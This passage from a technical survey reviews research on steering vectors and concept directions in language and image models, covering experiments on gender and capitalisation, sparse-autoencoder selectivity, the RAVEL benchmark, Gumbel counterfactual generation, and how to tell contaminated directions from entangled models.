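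*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives hierarchical structure from how often words appear near one another in text. The leading principal components of the word2vec embeddings for a WordNet subtree separate its broad branches, and later components separate finer ones. The same pattern appears in large language models, and it doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular. On this account, the geometry reflects how people use words rather than which combinations of concepts are possible.

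The 2024 method also covers only the last layer and single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", a member of the category "baseball players".

To find out whether two concepts are separable, a researcher has to try to fill every cell in the table of outputs. An empty cell means the concepts are not separable, whatever the angle between their directions. If they are separable, the angle can help check whether a model represents them separately. The researcher should compare that angle with those from shuffled word lists of the same sizes and overlaps, and should use different words for the check from those that defined the directions.

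## Does changing one concept inside a model leave the others alone?

Usually it doesn't, at least not completely. Researchers test this by adding a vector v to a model's internal state and measuring how far the target concept and the off-target concepts move. At the last layer, adding v at strength c changes the log-odds of a word y against another word y′ by

c v·[γ(y) − γ(y′)]

A good steering vector for gender makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king". The intervention theorem (section 2) guarantees this if gender and capitalization both have exact directions, but real directions are approximate. The guarantee does not extend to steering at earlier layers, because the rest of the network still has to process the altered state.

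### King, queen and a capital letter

Park and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA-2-7B in 2023. They used the words "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen", which vary in gender and capitalisation. They had ChatGPT-4 write contexts that should be followed by "king", such as "Arthur was a legendary", and kept the 15 for which the model ranked "king" as the most likely next word. They then added steering vectors at strengths up to 0.4.

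The male⇒female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". The capitalisation vector made "King" more likely relative to "king" but barely changed the likelihood of "queen" relative to "king". The French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either comparison.

The shift is the same in all fifteen contexts (section 5), so the experiment amounts to one measurement for each vector and word pair. It also covers only a few chosen words at a single next token.

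For the same experiment, Park and colleagues list the five most likely tokens after "Long live the" at each steering strength. "Queen" ranks above "queen" without steering and at a strength of 0.1, but below it from 0.2 on. As a side effect, then, the gender vector changed capitalisation among the female words, though it hardly did so among the male ones. This can happen when the four words don't form an exact parallelogram (section 2). The list shows only ranks, so the shift may have been small.

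At a strength of 0.1, the most likely token also changed from "king" to "Queen", with a capital letter. This could happen even if the gender vector didn't change the odds between "king" and "King" or between "queen" and "Queen". The model already preferred "king" to "King" and "Queen" to "queen", so making female words more likely also made capitals more likely.

### Unlikely styles in an image model

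People can judge side effects in a picture without choosing word pairs in advance. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, researchers tried to change an image's style while keeping its content, using 49 combinations of subject and style that rarely occur in training data, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Image models tend to get such requests wrong because they have learned which subjects go with which styles.

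The researchers compared three methods. Direct prompting simply asks for the combination. Concept composition adds the score vector for the style to the one for the content. Concept algebra, the method from the experiments with nurses (section 2), replaces only the part of the content's score that represents style. To find that part, one can compare prompts such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style". Ten people saw the results next to a reference image for the style and another for the content, and ranked them by how well they matched both:

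| Rated best | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| concept algebra | 47.6% |
| concept composition | 16.4% |
| direct prompting | 16.2% |
| all three bad | 19.8% |

Concept algebra and composition both use a vector for the style, but only concept algebra restricts where that vector can act. Its advantage over composition suggests that some of the damage comes from whatever else the style prompt adds to the image.

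The reported standard error for concept algebra is 2.3 percentage points, which is what 490 independent ratings would give. But the same ten people rated the same 49 sets of images, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The raters also gave one ranking for style and content together, so when an image ranked low, we can't tell whether the style had failed to change or the content had changed too.

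### Clean features with unclean effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured target and off-target effects separately in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences from a grammar that controls four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. All 48 combinations can occur, so the concepts are causally separable in Park and colleagues' sense.

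The two models were Pythia-70M (2023) and Gemma-2-2B (2024), both very small by current standards. Mueller and colleagues used probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder to look for the four concepts in the models' activations. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, is trained on the differences between the activations of two sentences, so it is closely related to the counterfactual-pair method.

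To imitate unbalanced data, the researchers varied the correlation between positive sentiment and science from 0 to 1 in the sentences used to train the probes and autoencoders. They kept the language models frozen, so what the models had learned about both concepts didn't change.

The autoencoders did well by the usual measures. For example, they scored high on a measure of how useful each feature is for predicting each concept, which equals 1 if the feature helps predict only one concept. Each concept still involved many features, and adding more features to a probe typically stopped helping much after about ten. Probes on the full activations identified concepts even better, but got worse once the correlation in their training data exceeded 0.5.

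Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely change others. For each concept value, such as "positive", they took the autoencoder feature that correlated with it most and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Separate probes at the last layer then measured the change in log-odds for every concept value. The selectivity of a feature is

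selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

Changes in other values of the same concept don't count, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. The average scores were:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
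| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

ReLU and Top-K are two standard designs that differ in how they keep most features inactive.

Each target has between seven and nine off-target values, depending on the concept, so a feature that moved everything equally would score about 0.12. A score of 0.25 means that the target moved roughly twice as far as the average off-target value, and 0.84 means nearly seven times as far. The features moved their own concepts more than the average off-target value, but in every case the off-target changes added up to more than the change in the target. A few individual features scored higher, with a best score of 1.29.

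The correlation in the training data made little difference. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in two, so most of the side effects must come from something else. At a correlation of 1, however, the training data did seem to affect the generated text. When steered towards positive sentiment, Pythia produced a line about "a high-fidelity material in the air-conditioning system", which sounds more technical than positive.

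The probes that measured the effects are also unlikely to be their source, because they performed at chance on the concepts they weren't trained for. But that check used ordinary sentences, and the probes may respond differently at five times a feature's highest value, which is far outside the normal range.

The method of choosing features doesn't explain the result either. Arad and others had found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for their influence on the output. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

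### Side effects that simply add up

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The change in log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). So the features don't interact, even though each one affects several concepts.

The effects of two vectors can add even when each vector changes both concepts. In the two-dimensional example from section 2, adding the gender direction (2, 1) to a context raises the log-odds for gender by 5 and for language by 2. Adding the language direction (0, 2) raises them by 2 and 4. Adding both directions raises them by 7 and 6, the sums of the separate effects.

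Subtracting one direction from another can also cancel additive side effects. Subtracting half of the language direction from the gender direction gives (2, 0), which is parallel to the correct steering vector and changes gender by 5 − 1 = 4 and language by 2 − 2 = 0. If the effects of features in a real model also add up when some features are subtracted, a weighted combination could be much more selective than any single feature. The side effects would cancel only on average, though, because they may vary from sentence to sentence.

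### Scoring both halves of the test

The RAVEL benchmark, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses factual questions about things such as cities to score whether an intervention changes the intended attribute and leaves others alone. For example, a researcher might take the part of a model's state that supposedly holds the country of Paris and replace it with the corresponding part for Tokyo. One score measures how often the model then names Japan as the country. Another measures how often its answers about other attributes, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same. The overall score averages the two, and because an intervention that does nothing gets about half the maximum score, reports should always give the two scores separately.

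The attributes of a city also include its continent. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, a perfect score requires the model to keep Paris in Europe, a combination no city has. A model that also moves Paris to Asia loses points, even though a city in Japan would be in Asia.

Mueller and colleagues write that two later benchmarks, AxBench and MIB, test how well a method steers one concept at a time. They report that simple supervised methods, such as probes and mean differences, generally beat sparse autoencoders in such evaluations. That ranking doesn't show which method has the fewest side effects on other concepts.

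### The same sentence from an altered model

A change in the next token affects every token after it, so a small side effect can grow as a model writes. This growth is hard to measure by comparing two generated texts, because a model picks each token partly at random and the texts will differ even without an intervention.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by keeping the randomness fixed. They write the choice of the next token as

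next token = the y with the largest λ(x)·γ(y) + U(y)

where each U(y) is an independent random number from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. Choosing tokens this way gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Suppose "king" has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.3, while "queen" has a score of 1.0 and noise of 0.9. "King" wins by 2.3 to 1.9. If an intervention raises the score of "queen" by 0.2, "king" still wins, but if it raises the score by 0.5, the word changes to "queen".

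The noise behind an existing sentence is unknown, but it must have led the model to select each word in that sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise values that meet this condition and then run the altered model with the same values. If the intervention doesn't affect a sentence, the altered model produces the same sentence.

One study tested several interventions on GPT2-XL (2019) and LLaMA3-8b (2024). Some edited a single fact, moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome or koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Others steered towards honesty or from male to female, and one was ordinary instruction tuning. For each intervention, the original model continued 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words. Few of these sentences were about the Louvre, koalas or gender, so an intervention without side effects should have left most of them unchanged.

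The fact edits caused the least change, with an edit distance of 10% to 15% between the original and the new text. Steering and instruction tuning caused more. After instruction tuning, for example, an Egyptian weightlifter became a squash player. The researchers tested the fact edits only on GPT2-XL because they couldn't make them work on LLaMA3-8b, so some of the difference between methods may come from the models. Edit distance also counts changes in characters or words rather than concepts, and changing one word early in a sentence can change the rest of it.

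Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of them placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The edit also changed other details. One sentence originally had Bernard le Gendre founding the Louvre in Paris in 1308, but the new version has Pope Hadrian founding it in Rome in 1108. The researchers count such changes as evidence that the edit isn't minimal, but some may be inferences that a good model should make from the new location, since a pope is a sensible founder for a museum in medieval Rome.

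The method also depends on its assumption about noise, because other ways of drawing random tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactual sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues chose the Gumbel version partly because a word can then change only if the intervention raises the new word's probability relative to the old one's.

### What successful steering establishes

Steering can work without revealing how a model represents a concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates three questions and shows that evidence for one doesn't settle the next. The questions are whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case.

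Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If replacing the activations at some layer makes the model refuse, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't establish that the intervention has isolated the model's refusal mechanism, or that it will work against new ways of tricking the model. Similarly, a vector that turns "king" into "queen" gives control over that choice, but doesn't establish that the model has a variable for gender that it uses across different texts and tasks.

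Successfully steering a model's output with a vector is weak evidence that the vector changes only the intended concept. Adding a vector at the last layer raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" whenever its dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) is positive, which is true of half of all directions. Requiring that the probability of "King" relative to "king" stay fixed removes only one of LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. A huge number of vectors would therefore do equally well in an experiment that checks only one or two off-target concepts.

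Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. The only way to shrink it is to observe more kinds of variation. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, a method that learns from differences can't recover either one separately.

### Telling the causes apart

A side effect can mean that the direction is contaminated, that the model is entangled, or that the concepts aren't separable in the world. A contaminated direction contains something that a better direction would leave out. In an entangled model, no direction changes the target alone. If the concepts aren't separable, a change in the other concept is simply correct. Each cause calls for a different test:

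| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| contaminated direction | an age direction from prompts about young women and old men (section 6) | estimate the direction again from balanced pairs, or search for a better one |
| entangled model | possibly the features in Pythia and Gemma | check whether the side effect remains for the best direction anyone can find |
| concepts not separable | steering to German, which capitalises nouns (section 9) | try to write a correct example of the missing combination |

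The test for separability comes first because it needs no model, but it can be harder than it looks. Mueller and colleagues' grammar produces text for all 48 combinations of concepts, but negative science text mentions a "discredited theory" and negative fantasy text a "malevolent dragon". The words that express sentiment depend on the domain, much as the visible signs of sex differ between deer and humans. So the concepts can occur in every combination, but they may not correspond to separate parts of the text.

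A researcher can test whether a direction is contaminated by looking for a better one. They can choose a vector that changes the target concept but not the off-target concepts on one set of texts, then try it on new texts. If it also works there, the original direction was at fault. The additive effects in Pythia and Gemma make this approach promising, since a combination of features might cancel much of each feature's unwanted effect.

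Entanglement is harder to establish, because a failed search may only mean that nobody has found the right vector or layer. It is also a matter of degree. With one off-target contrast, there is always a vector that changes the target and leaves that contrast alone, unless the two directions are parallel. But capitalization gives slightly different vectors for different word pairs, such as "King" minus "king" and "Queen" minus "queen", and a clean steering vector has to be perpendicular to all of them. With thousands of pairs, there may be no such vector, in which case even the best one will have some side effects.

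Correlated concepts need one more check, because steering a model from male to female may change the occupation in its output only by making some occupations more likely (section 7). The researcher can repeat the test with a text that already describes the person as an engineer. If steering still affects occupation, either the direction or the model mixes it with gender.

Controlling the model's own training data would separate these possibilities further. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between sentiment and domain only in the data for their probes and autoencoders. One could train small models from scratch on sentences from the same grammar, with sentiment and domain independent for some models and correlated at 0.9 for others, and estimate every direction from balanced sentences. If the side effects were larger in the models trained on correlated text, even for the best directions,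 the correlation would have entangled the concepts within the models themselves.
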